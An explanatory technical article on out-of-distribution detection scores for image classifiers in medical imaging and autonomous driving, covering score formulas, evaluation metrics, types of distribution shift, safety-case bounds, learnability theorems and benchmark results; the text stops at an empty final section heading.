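# Out-of-distribution scores in medical imaging and autonomous vehicles: what they can and cannot show about safety

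## What an out-of-distribution score measures

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score is a number that software calculates for one input to a machine-learning model, such as an X-ray or a frame from a car's camera. The score should rise as the input differs more from the model's training data. Developers often design the system to use the model's output when the score is low and to switch to a person or a fallback procedure when it is high.

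Suppose a classifier learned to recognise pneumonia from chest X-rays taken on two makes of scanner, and a hospital then gives it an image from a third make. The image gets an out-of-distribution score of 0.2, below the hospital's cut-off of 0.5, so the software sends the classifier's answer, "no pneumonia", to the ward, and nobody looks at the image again that day. The low score means that the image resembled the training images by one particular measure, but it doesn't show whether the patient has pneumonia.

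Some vocabulary goes with this case. The *training distribution* is the probability distribution over images and correct labels from which the training set is a sample. An *OOD input* comes from a different distribution, as the third scanner's image does. The software compares the score $S(x)$ of an image $x$ with a *threshold* $\tau$, in a rule that Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, write in essentially this form:

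$$\text{flag } x \text{ if } S(x) > \tau, \qquad \text{accept } x \text{ if } S(x) \le \tau.$$

A *flagged* image goes to review or fallback, and the system uses the classifier's output for an *accepted* one. The image from the third scanner was accepted, so it is a *missed OOD input* whether or not the classifier read it correctly. If the classifier was wrong, the image is also an *accepted error*, a term that includes wrong answers on familiar images. A *false alarm* is a flagged image that the classifier would have read correctly.

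Developers usually set the threshold $\tau$ without using any OOD images. They score a set of in-distribution images and pick the value that accepts a large share of them, typically 95% (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022, *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*). At 95%, this choice sends about one in-distribution image in twenty to review.

Modern work on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection starts with Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). A later survey, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), credits them with coining the phrase "out-of-distribution detection" and with showing how to evaluate a detector by reusing existing image collections as the OOD examples. The underlying idea is older. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't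 Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1994 paper by Bishop for the proposal that a system should refuse inputs of a kind that was rare in training. Statisticians had also studied outliers for decades, though *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an outlier can be a rare draw from the training distribution itself.

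### The main families of score

Most scores reuse quantities that an image classifier calculates anyway. The classifier first turns the image into a feature vector $\phi(x)$, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers from its next-to-last layer. From the features it calculates one number per class, the logit $f_k(x)$, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

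$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

In all the formulas below, a higher score means a more unusual image. Many papers use the opposite convention, where a higher score means a more familiar image, so readers have to check the direction before comparing scores.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline is the maximum softmax probability, the probability of the winning class. The idea is that a classifier tends to give its top class less probability on an unfamiliar image. In the unreversed direction the score is

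$$S_{\text{softmax}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x).$$

Suppose a classifier with three classes outputs logits of 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. The top class has a softmax probability of 54.6/58.3 = 0.936, so the score is 1 − 0.936 = 0.064.

The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed, keeps the total that the softmax function divides away:

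$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)/T}.$$

The constant $T$ is the temperature, set to 1 here. In the example, the energy is −log 58.3, or −4.07. If all three logits rise by 3, to 7, 4 and 3, the softmax score stays at 0.064 while the energy falls to −7.07. Energy therefore depends on the overall size of the logits, while the softmax score depends only on the gaps between them. The energy score rests on the idea that training lowers the energy of the training images, so a high energy suggests an image unlike them. Liu and colleagues apply their threshold to $-E(x)$, so in their version a low value suggests an image unlike the training images.

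Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, went back a step, from the logits to the features. They model the training features of each class as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud and measure how far the new image lies from the centre of the nearest cloud, in units of the cloud's own spread. This is the Mahalanobis distance, here squared:

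$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c).$$

The vector $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix that all the classes share. The score uses $\Sigma$ to measure departures from the average relative to how much the features vary. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a departure of 10 adds 100 to the score in the first feature and 1 in the second. Lee and colleagues use the negative of this score. Their full method also calculates it at several layers of the network and takes a weighted sum of the results.

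A nearest-neighbour score drops the assumption about the shape of the clouds. Sun and colleagues first scale every feature vector to length 1, giving $z = \phi(x)/\lVert\phi(x)\rVert$, then sort the training images by their distance from the new one and take the distance to the $k$-th:

$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert.$$

Because all the vectors have length 1, the score lies between 0 and 2. It is low only when at least $k$ training images lie close by, so with $k = 1$ a single unusual training image is enough to make it low. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for one training set of 50,000 small photographs.

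The last family needs a second model. A generative model $p_\theta(x)$ learns the probability density of the training images themselves, without labels: its designers choose the parameters $\theta$ that make the average of $\log p_\theta$ over the training set as large as possible. The score is the negative log-likelihood,

$$S_{\text{lik}}(x) = -\log p_\theta(x),$$

which is high where the density is low. Nalisnick and colleagues give the intuition: in a region of low density the classifier probably had too few training examples for a reliable decision. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation*, set out the plain density score in reversed form and then study a variant, the ratio of the density under the training distribution to the density under a broader "base" distribution of images.

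### AUROC and FPR@95

To compare detectors, researchers need a test set with both in-distribution and OOD images, and a measure other than accuracy. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that if one class is far more common than the other, a detector can achieve high accuracy by always guessing the common class.

In a hypothetical example, 20 in-distribution images have scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and five out-of-distribution (OOD) images have scores of 6.5, 15.5, 19.5, 23 and 30.

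AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution one, so we can calculate it by counting pairs. Here, five OOD images and 20 in-distribution images make 100 pairs. The OOD image at 6.5 scores higher than 6 of the in-distribution images, and the other four score higher than 15, 19, 20 and 20 of them. The OOD image therefore has the higher score in 80 of the 100 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means complete separation.

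FPR@95 is the false positive rate when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. In-distribution images are the positive class, so a false positive is an OOD image that the detector misses. In this example, a threshold of 19 accepts 19 of the 20 in-distribution images. It also accepts two of the five OOD images, those with scores of 6.5 and 15.5, so FPR@95 is 40%.

If OOD is the positive class instead, the same detector on the same data has to flag at least 95% of the OOD images. There are only five, so it has to flag all of them, and the threshold drops to 6. At that threshold it also flags the 14 in-distribution images with scores from 7 to 20. FPR@95 is now the share of in-distribution images sent to review, which is 70%.

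Papers differ on which class they treat as positive, and the convention can be easy to miss. Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues treat in-distribution as positive. So does *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which describes the false positive rate as the fraction of OOD samples misclassified when 95% of in-distribution images are correctly identified. Lee and colleagues use the same convention but report the true negative rate, which is one minus the false positive rate and would be 60% in the first calculation above. Hendrycks and Gimpel treat each class as positive in turn, and note that swapping the classes leaves AUROC unchanged if the sign of the score is also flipped.

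AUROC and FPR@95 also do not depend on how common OOD inputs are. With the threshold at 19, a hospital where one image in ten is OOD would accept 855 of every 900 familiar images and 40 of every 100 OOD images, so about 4.5% of its accepted images would be OOD. At a hospital where one image in a hundred is OOD, the share would be about 0.4%.

### Kinds of shift

An input can be OOD for different reasons. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, and Li and colleagues both discuss the definitions of two of the standard categories, covariate shift and semantic shift. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes but the distribution of correct labels for a given input, $p(y \mid x)$, does not. In a semantic shift, a class appears that the model has no label for, so any label it assigns to that class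 is wrong. Evaluations of medical and driving systems also need categories for changes in the mix of cases and for changes in the equipment.

| Shift | What changes | Medical example | Driving example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | The look of the inputs, with the correct label for each input unchanged | A child's chest X-ray reaches a model that learned only from adults | A model that learned from daytime images runs at night |
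| Semantic | A new class appears | A patient has a rare disease that is missing from the model's list of labels | A car built for Europe meets a Chinese traffic sign |
| Subgroup | How common each group or type of case is | A model from a general hospital moves to a clinic where most patients are over 80 | A pedestrian detector moves from a business district to streets around a school |
| Acquisition | How the image is made | A hospital changes its scanner or its imaging protocol | A camera starts to produce blurred frames |

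Most acquisition shifts are also covariate shifts, since a new scanner changes how an image looks but not the diagnosis. Hong and colleagues list seven factors that can shift in medical imaging: modality (such as X-ray or CT), body area, imaging view, image quality, acquisition protocol and pre-processing, target class, and patient cohort. They classify changes in view, quality, protocol and cohort as covariate shifts. The separate term "acquisition shift" is useful because these shifts come from the equipment or procedure, which a hospital can check without knowing anything about its patients.

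Subgroup shift is the odd one out. Write the training distribution as a mixture of groups,

$$p(x) = \sum_g \pi_g\, p(x \mid g),$$

where $\pi_g$ is the share of group $g$. In a pure subgroup shift only the shares $\pi_g$ move. Every single image could have come from the training set, and the change is visible only in a batch.

*Near OOD* inputs closely resemble the training data, while *far OOD* inputs hardly resemble it at all. For a chest X-ray classifier, an X-ray with poor contrast is near OOD and a slice from a chest CT scan is far OOD. Hong and colleagues use these examples to argue for distinguishing the two cases, because the poor X-ray retains enough of the usual features that the model may still classify it correctly, but any prediction for the CT slice is meaningless. They call a mismatch of modality or body area a contextual shift.

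### What a safety certificate would have to state

Safety engineers reason about harm in a stated setting, usually by making a *safety case*, which Hodge and colleagues describe as documented evidence with a structured chain of arguments. For an autonomous vehicle, the setting is the *operational design domain*, the conditions under which its designers intend it to operate. Nobody can assume that the safety guarantees hold outside those conditions.

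For a system that uses an OOD score as a gate, a safety certificate would be a justified bound on the probability of a harmful output among accepted inputs, under stated conditions of use:

$$P(\text{harmful output} \mid S(x) \le \tau,\ \text{conditions } C) \le \varepsilon.$$

Someone has to decide which outputs are harmful. Missing a pneumonia probably is, but mislabeling an old, healed rib fracture may not be.

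The conditions $C$ have to include the mix of cases. Suppose the pneumonia classifier gives harmful answers on 2% of the adult images that the detector accepts and on 20% of the accepted children's images. If children make up 5% of accepted images, the overall rate is 2.9%. If they make up 40%, the rate is 9.2% with the same model and threshold.

The bound also needs a justification. One simple justification is a trial on independent cases from the stated conditions. If 3,000 accepted images produce no harmful output, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harmful output is about 0.1%. This limit applies only under the conditions of the trial.

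The conditions of use also don't match the training distribution. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign that is rare but does appear on the roads a car is built for. The sign is inside the operational design domain, so the certificate has to cover it, but it may appear in so few training images that the model never learned it. By contrast, a Chinese sign in front of a car built for European roads is outside the domain.

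Out-of-distribution scores depend on the new image, the training data and the network's parameters, but not on the image's correct label or the harm a wrong answer would cause. A network can classify an unusual image correctly or an ordinary one incorrectly. A developer who wants to derive a bound $\varepsilon$ from a threshold $\tau$ therefore needs separate evidence about the errors among accepted inputs and the harm they cause.

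## Theory: why an accepted input can still be misread

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give separate definitions for the inputs that match the training data and the inputs that a model gets right. They write $f(x)$ for the model's answer on an input $x$ and $\Omega(x)$ for the correct answer, and define the *model scope* as the set of inputs on which the model is correct:

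$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}.$$

The *in-distribution domain* $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ID}}$ is the set of inputs that come from the same distribution as the training data. It depends on the task and the training set but not on the model. If a developer trains a second network on the same images, the in-distribution domain stays the same, although the model scope will probably change.

### The four combinations

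Suppose 1,000 chest X-rays reach the pneumonia classifier, 900 from the training distribution and 100 from a new scanner. The classifier misreads 45 of the 900 and 40 of the 100. Suppose also that the OOD detector is perfect, flagging all 100 images from the new scanner and none of the others.

| | In model scope (classifier right) | Out of model scope (classifier wrong) | Result with a perfect OOD detector |
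|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 855 | 45 | All 900 accepted, with 45 accepted errors |
| OOD | 60 | 40 | All 100 flagged, with 60 false alarms |

Without the detector, the error rate is 85 in 1,000, or 8.5%. With it, the error rate among accepted images is 45 in 900, or 5%. That is a real improvement, but 5% is also the floor, because for a perfect OOD detector

$$P(f(x) \neq \Omega(x) \mid \text{accepted}) = P(f(x) \neq \Omega(x) \mid x \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{ID}}).$$

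The right-hand side is the classifier's ordinary error rate on familiar images. To get below that rate, a developer needs a better classifier or a score that also rises on familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. Such a score would flag some familiar images, so it would look worse as an OOD detector even though it made the system safer.

When the OOD images show a disease that the classifier has no label for, every label it can give is wrong. The cell that held 60 images is then empty, but the 45 accepted errors remain.

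Guérin and colleagues conclude that developers should judge a *runtime monitor*, the component that decides during operation whether to use a model's output, by how well it rejects wrong outputs. They also point out that the boundary of the in-distribution domain is unclear. When they moderately brighten a set of test photographs, their classifier still gets about 80% right, and no obvious rule determines whether those photographs are now OOD. Model scope, the set of inputs the model gets right, is unambiguous where labels exist. But a hospital doesn't have the correct label when it makes a decision, so developers can only measure model scope on a labelled test set, and the result may not hold under other conditions.

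### Images with the same features

The softmax, energy, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores, in their usual forms, depend on the image only through the feature vector $\phi(x)$. So does the classifier's answer. We can write the score as $S(x) = g(\phi(x))$ and the answer as $f(x) = h(\phi(x))$. Now take two images with the same features and different correct labels:

$$\phi(x_1) = \phi(x_2), \qquad \Omega(x_1) \neq \Omega(x_2).$$

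The classifier gives both images the same label because $h$ receives the same numbers for each, so it is wrong about at least one. The two scores are also equal, so the system either accepts both images and lets an error through, or flags both, which is a false alarm if the classifier was right about one. Changing the formula for $g$ or the threshold cannot make the system accept one image and flag the other.

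A weaker version holds for features that are merely close. If $g$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance in feature space, then

$$|S(x_1) - S(x_2)| \le L\, \lVert \phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2) \rVert,$$

and a threshold separates the two images only if it happens to fall in the small gap between their scores.

Classifiers routinely discard differences between images. A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 50,176 numbers, and a network may reduce them to 512 features, so many different images must end up with the same or nearly the same features. Training only lowers the error on the training classes, and the features can lose a detail that doesn't help to separate those classes without increasing that error. Li and colleagues describe a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. Its features for dogs almost coincide with its features for cats, and a Mahalanobis score separates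 dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

A developer can make such collisions rarer by adding features from earlier layers, as Lee and colleagues do, or by scoring the pixels with a separate generative model. Neither helps when the image isn't enough to determine the diagnosis. An early infection may not show on an X-ray, so a sick patient and a healthy one can have practically the same image. We then can't use $\Omega(x)$, which gives one correct answer per image, and need the probability $p(y \mid x)$ of each diagnosis $y$ given the image.

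### When the correct answer changes and the images do not

Machine-learning researchers usually call the reverse of a covariate shift a *concept shift*, in which $p(y \mid x)$ changes but the distribution of images $p(x)$ does not.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 accepted X-rays show a certain patchy shadow, and the classifier labels all of them "bacterial pneumonia." When the training data was collected, 90 of every 100 patients with this shadow had bacterial pneumonia. Later, a virus that produces the same shadow becomes common and bacterial cases become rarer, so only 40 of every 100 patients with the shadow have bacterial pneumonia. The classifier's errors on these images rise from 10 to 60 per 1,000 accepted images, although the images look the same as before.

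No OOD score can detect this. The score $S(x)$ is a function of the image, so if the images have the same distribution before and after the change, the scores do too. The error rate among accepted images is

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{accepted}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,1 - p(f(x) \mid x)\;\big|\; S(x) \le \tau\,\big],$$

where $p(f(x) \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier's answer is right for a patient with image $x$. The change alters this probability and leaves the accepted set alone.

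A *population monitor*, which tests whether recent inputs as a group differ from a reference group, also can't detect a concept shift that leaves the images unchanged. It uses only the images, so a larger batch doesn't help. The same problem would arise on the road if a government lowered the speed limit that a town-name sign implies. The sign would look the same to the car's camera, but the car's old reading of it would be wrong. Evidence of a concept shift comes from information about the correct labels, such as later laboratory results or a change in the traffic code.

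### What feature distance and uncertainty measure

Li and colleagues accept that the usual scores do reasonably well on some benchmarks, but object that they don't measure what a developer wants to know, which is the probability that an image came from another distribution. A feature-based score measures how far the image's features lie from the training features. A score based on the classifier's outputs, such as the softmax score, measures how unsure the classifier is about which of its labels to give.

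An image's measured distance from the training data depends on how heavily each feature is weighted. The Mahalanobis score weights features according to how much they vary in the training data, but the features it weights heavily may not be the ones that reveal an unfamiliar image. The revealing features also differ from one kind of OOD image to the next, so a developer who has only training images can't tell in advance which features to weight heavily.

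Using uncertainty as an OOD score conflates *label uncertainty*, doubt about which known class is right, with *OOD uncertainty*, doubt about whether the image belongs to the training distribution. An X-ray with signs of both pneumonia and heart failure may be hard to label even though it belongs to that distribution. Conversely, Li and colleagues describe a cat-and-dog classifier that confidently mislabels an airplane because the airplane happens to have features that distinguish cats from dogs.

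These two failures don't matter equally for safety. Li and colleagues count flagging a familiar image as a mistake in OOD detection. It could be a success by Guérin and colleagues' standard, since a classifier is more likely to misread an ambiguous X-ray than a clear one. Confidently mislabelling an airplane is a failure by both standards.

Some researchers have tried to separate the two kinds of doubt with *epistemic uncertainty*, uncertainty about which model is correct given limited data. They keep a probability distribution $q$ over the model's parameters $\Theta$ instead of a single setting, and split the total uncertainty in two:

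$$\underbrace{\mathcal{H}\big(\mathbb{E}_{q}[p(y \mid x, \Theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\mathcal{H}(p(y \mid x, \Theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{I}(Y;\Theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. The aleatoric part is the uncertainty in each plausible model's prediction, averaged across the models, and more data does not remove it. The epistemic part, the mutual information between the label and the parameters, is large when the models' predictions differ. Ideally, they differ most on images unlike the training data.

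Li and colleagues reply that this disagreement shrinks as training data accumulates, even for inputs that are still unfamiliar. For example, suppose a one-parameter model gives an input $x$ the logit $wx$, the training inputs lie between −1 and 1, and $n$ training examples leave the weight $w$ with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. At $x = 50$, far outside the training range, the logit has a standard deviation of $50/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 examples this is 5, so plausible models give very different answers. With a million examples it is 0.05 and they nearly agree, though $x = 50$ is still as far from the training data as before. If low epistemic uncertainty meant that an input was in-distribution, no input would be OOD once the training set was large enough.

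This argument is strongest for models whose parameters the data can determine, such as the single linear layer in Li and colleagues' demonstration. A large network can have many parameter settings that give the same predictions on the training distribution but different predictions elsewhere. The networks in an ensemble might therefore still disagree on unfamiliar images however much training data they get, though disagreement isn't guaranteed for any particular image.

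### Density and the probability of being OOD

A generative model seems to offer a way around all this, because it estimates the density $p(x)$ of the training images directly. But a low density is still not the same as a high probability of being OOD. Let $\pi$ be the share of OOD inputs. By Bayes' rule, the odds that $x$ is OOD are

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{P(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})}.$$

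The generative model estimates only the denominator of the last fraction. The numerator depends on the OOD inputs, and the training images contain no information about them.

Li and colleagues illustrate the point with inputs that are single numbers. In-distribution inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs from one with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The density ratio works out as

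$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})} = e^{2x-2}.$$

The inputs $x = 2$ and $x = -2$ have the same in-distribution density, 0.054, so a density score gives them the same value. Yet if half of all inputs are OOD, the probability of being OOD is 88% for $x = 2$ and about 0.25% for $x = -2$.

A worse model of the training data can even be a better detector. Suppose the developer models the training data as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1, so that the score is $(x-\mu)^2/2$ plus a constant. The correct model has $\mu = 0$. Li and colleagues show that the best detector of these OOD inputs has $\mu = -\infty$, because the score then simply rises with $x$. A mean of −3 already comes very close:

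| Model | AUROC if OOD inputs have mean 2 | AUROC if OOD inputs have mean −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, $\mu = 0$ | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Wrong, $\mu = -3$ | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The wrong model does better only because its error happens to point away from the OOD inputs. If those inputs lie on the other side, the same model does far worse than chance. A developer who doesn't know where OOD inputs will fall can't use the training data to choose between the two models.

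Density also depends on how the software records an image. If a brightness $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, every value has density 1. If the software stores $u = x^2$ instead, the density becomes $1/(2\sqrt{u})$, which is 5 for the dark value $x = 0.1$ and 0.56 for the bright value $x = 0.9$. The ratio in Bayes' rule stays the same, because its numerator and denominator change by the same factor.

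Even a perfect density estimate can capture the wrong level of detail. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that captured the frequency of each breed would typically give a dog a density 100 times lower than a cat, which doesn't help someone who wants to detect other animals.

### High likelihoods for unfamiliar images

Generative models can also fail on images that any person would call unfamiliar. Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assign higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Models trained on pictures of clothing do the same with handwritten digits. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) reports that one clothing model detected the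 digits with an AUROC of 0.097, which means that it scored the digit as more familiar in about 90% of random pairs of a digit and a clothing picture.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists three proposed explanations: the difference between high density and high probability mass, estimation errors, and the influence of low-level image features.

In high dimensions, the point with the highest probability density can be far from nearly all the samples. If an image had 10,000 independent pixel values, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, almost every sample would lie about 100 units from the origin, even though the density is highest at the origin. The region that contains nearly all the samples is called the *typical set*. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes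 flagging an input that falls outside the model's typical set, even if the model assigns it high density. Wang, Dai and colleagues start from the same observation in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020).

Zhang and colleagues find this explanation implausible. It requires that sampling from the distribution of animal and vehicle photographs could, very rarely, produce a house number, and they don't expect that to happen even in an infinite sample. They admit that nobody can test this. If they are right, the true density of a house number under that distribution is zero, and the trained model's estimate is wrong.

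They show how small the error can be. Let the training distribution be uniform over a million images, so each has probability $10^{-6}$, and let there be 10,000 OOD images with true probability zero. Suppose the model moves 1% of the probability from the training images to the OOD images, spread evenly. Each training image now has probability $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$ and each OOD image has $10^{-6}$. The model ranks every OOD image as more likely than every training image, which is an AUROC of 0. Yet the usual checks on a generative model would hardly reveal the fault, because it would generate an OOD image only once in a hundred draws and its average log-likelihood on training images is worse by only about 0.01.

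In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) suggest how such errors arise. Normalizing flows, generative models built from invertible steps, learn correlations between neighbouring pixels and general-purpose transformations that aren't specific to the training images. This explanation is compatible with an error of estimation.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained the clothing model to assign lower likelihood to digits. The AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of the clothing pictures fell only from −1550 to −1562. So the network could rank the two correctly, but it needed digits during training to do so.

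Replacing density with typicality doesn't solve the problem either, because someone has to choose which property should be typical. In the 10,000-pixel example, the origin is very atypical if we measure distance from the origin, but, as Li and colleagues point out, it is typical if we measure the average pixel value, which is close to 0 in almost every sample. And *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs* reports drastic differences between generative models on the same pairs of datasets.

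### What the impossibility theorems prove

Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on any score computed from one input at a time, with or without a generative model. The limit holds even if the detector uses the exact in-distribution density. They assume only that, with positive probability, the score does not determine which input produced it, because different inputs share scores. Under that assumption, there is some other distribution $Q$ on which the detector flags the same share of inputs as on the training distribution at every threshold, so its AUROC for $Q$ is 0.5.

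The proof builds $Q$ by moving probability between inputs that have the same score. Suppose training contains four images, A, B, C and D, each with probability 1/4. A and B have a score of 1, and C and D have a score of 2. A new hospital sends only A and C, each half of the time, so half of the scores are still 1 and half are still 2. If images with scores below 1.5 are accepted and the classifier misreads A but not B, the error rate among accepted images rises from 50% to 100%.

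The training distribution already contained every image in this example, so the new hospital is a case of subgroup shift. The theorem guarantees that every score fails to detect some shift, but it doesn't show that a hospital is likely to encounter such a shift.

They also show that if an OOD input has a positive probability of falling where in-distribution inputs also occur, every detector has a positive probability of error. The two normal distributions above overlap in this way, and no score can reach an AUROC above 0.92 on them.

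Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask whether a developer could learn a good detector from enough in-distribution data. This extends work that they published in 2022. They study semantic shift, and their detectors also classify the inputs that they accept. OOD detection is *learnable* over a family of distribution pairs if some algorithm, given $n$ labelled in-distribution examples, produces a detector $h_n$ with

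$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(h_n) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0,$$

for every pair in the family. $R$ is the expected loss on a mixture of in-distribution and OOD inputs, $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of available detectors, and the same sequence $\epsilon(n)$ must work for all pairs. Their main results for this criterion are:

| Family of distribution pairs | Assumptions | Conclusion |
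|---|---|---|
| All pairs | The available detectors include at least two that divide inputs into ID and OOD differently | Not learnable |
| Pairs that do not overlap | $\mathcal{H}$ has finite VC dimension (a measure of its capacity); for each input, some detector flags it; there is no finite limit on how many inputs a detector can accept | Not learnable |
| Pairs that do not overlap | Fully connected networks, or softmax or energy scores built on them; confusing two known classes costs no more than flagging a known class | Learnable for some network size if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite |
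| Pairs with finitely many in-distribution distributions | Inputs are bounded | Learnable if and only if, for each in-distribution distribution, a single detector can come arbitrarily close to the best loss on it and on all its OOD partners |

The negative result for all pairs arises because ID and OOD inputs can overlap. If all mistakes are equally bad, the best decision where both kinds of input occur is to flag $x$ when $\alpha\, p(x \mid \text{OOD})$ exceeds $(1-\alpha)\, p(x \mid \text{ID})$, where $\alpha$ is the share of OOD inputs. The training data contains no information about $\alpha$ or $p(x \mid \text{OOD})$, so more of it doesn't help. Fang and colleagues prove similar negative results for AUROC.

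The positive result for finite inputs formally covers digital images, since a greyscale image of 50,176 pixels with 256 brightness levels has a finite number of possible values, about $10^{120{,}836}$. But Fang and colleagues also show that, with one known class and finitely many inputs, learning over all non-overlapping pairs requires a set of detectors that contains almost every possible way of dividing the inputs, which is far beyond the capacity of any real network.

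Even when detection is "learnable", a detector may still make many mistakes, because the definition compares it with the best detector in $\mathcal{H}$, which may itself make many. These include mistakes on familiar images, such as the 45 accepted errors in the earlier table.

### What restrictions buy and what they cost

Real shifts are not arbitrary, as these theorems allow them to be. A new scanner changes contrast and noise in ways that engineers can describe, and nobody selects a hospital's patients because a score would miss them. Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable, with suitable detectors, when every OOD input lies more than a fixed distance from all in-distribution inputs. Under this restriction and some technical conditions, the nearest-neighbour method of Sun and colleagues approaches the best possible detector as the amount of data grows. *A Closer Look at the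 Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) instead relaxes the definition of learnability by no longer requiring one learning rate that holds in every case. Several of the negative results then become positive.

If the developer can describe the OOD distribution, the likelihood ratio gives the best possible test for detecting inputs from it. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their theorem that developers should state which OOD distributions matter before they compare scores. A developer with examples of OOD images can also train the classifier with an extra "none of these" class. Li and colleagues find that this works only when the examples closely resemble the OOD images that turn up later, a condition they consider unrealistic for autonomous driving.

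Each restriction becomes a condition in the safety claim. A developer who relies on a minimum distance has to argue that no OOD input will come closer, and the training images can't establish that. The condition also excludes many near-OOD inputs, such as an X-ray that differs from the training images only by a faint sign of an unlisted disease. Fang and colleagues say it is an open question whether near-OOD detection is feasible.

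A developer who lists the expected shifts must also account for unlisted ones. Suppose a safety claim allows harmful outputs on 0.1% of accepted images, and an unlisted shift affects 0.5% of all images. If the detector is no better than chance on that shift, it accepts those images as often as the others, so they also make up 0.5% of accepted images. If the classifier gives harmful outputs on 40% of them, this shift alone leads to harmful outputs on 0.2% of accepted images, twice the allowance. The developer would need separate evidence that unlisted shifts are rarer than this, or that the classifier gives harmful outputs on a smaller share of the affected images.

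## Experiments on standard image benchmarks

An OOD detector can accept a model's wrong answers no matter how well it recognises unfamiliar images. Researchers can measure how often this happens, usually on public sets of labelled images, where they can check every answer. These sets include CIFAR-10, its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers), and ImageNet-1K (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

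### A simulated perfect detector

Guérin and colleagues tested a DenseNet and a ResNet for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, using nine OOD sets per dataset. Three sets contained new classes, three were covariate shifts (brighter, blurred or pixelated test images), and three were adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes that make a network misclassify an image. This made 27 OOD sets and, with two networks for each, 54 scenarios.

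The experimenters knew which images were OOD, so they could simulate a perfect detector, one that flagged every OOD image and nothing else. They measured its *recall*, the share of the network's errors that it flagged, and its *precision*, the share of flagged images that the network got wrong. In the 18 scenarios with new classes, the median recall was below 0.93, so in at least half of them the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors. Recall was even lower for covariate shifts and adversarial attacks. Precision was lower too, because the network classified many of the altered images correctly.

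One of the ResNets labels 93.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but only 55.2% after their brightness is tripled. With 10,000 images of each kind, it makes 630 errors on the originals and 4,480 on the bright copies. A perfect OOD detector flags every bright copy and no originals, so it catches 4,480 of the 5,110 errors (a recall of 0.88), but only 4,480 of the 10,000 images it flags are errors (a precision of 0.45).

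Recall also depends on the mix of images. With 1,000 bright copies instead of 10,000, the same detector on the same network flags 448 errors and still accepts 630, so recall falls to 0.42. Recall should therefore be much lower in a hospital where OOD images are rare than on a benchmark with many of them.

### Ranking detectors by the errors they catch

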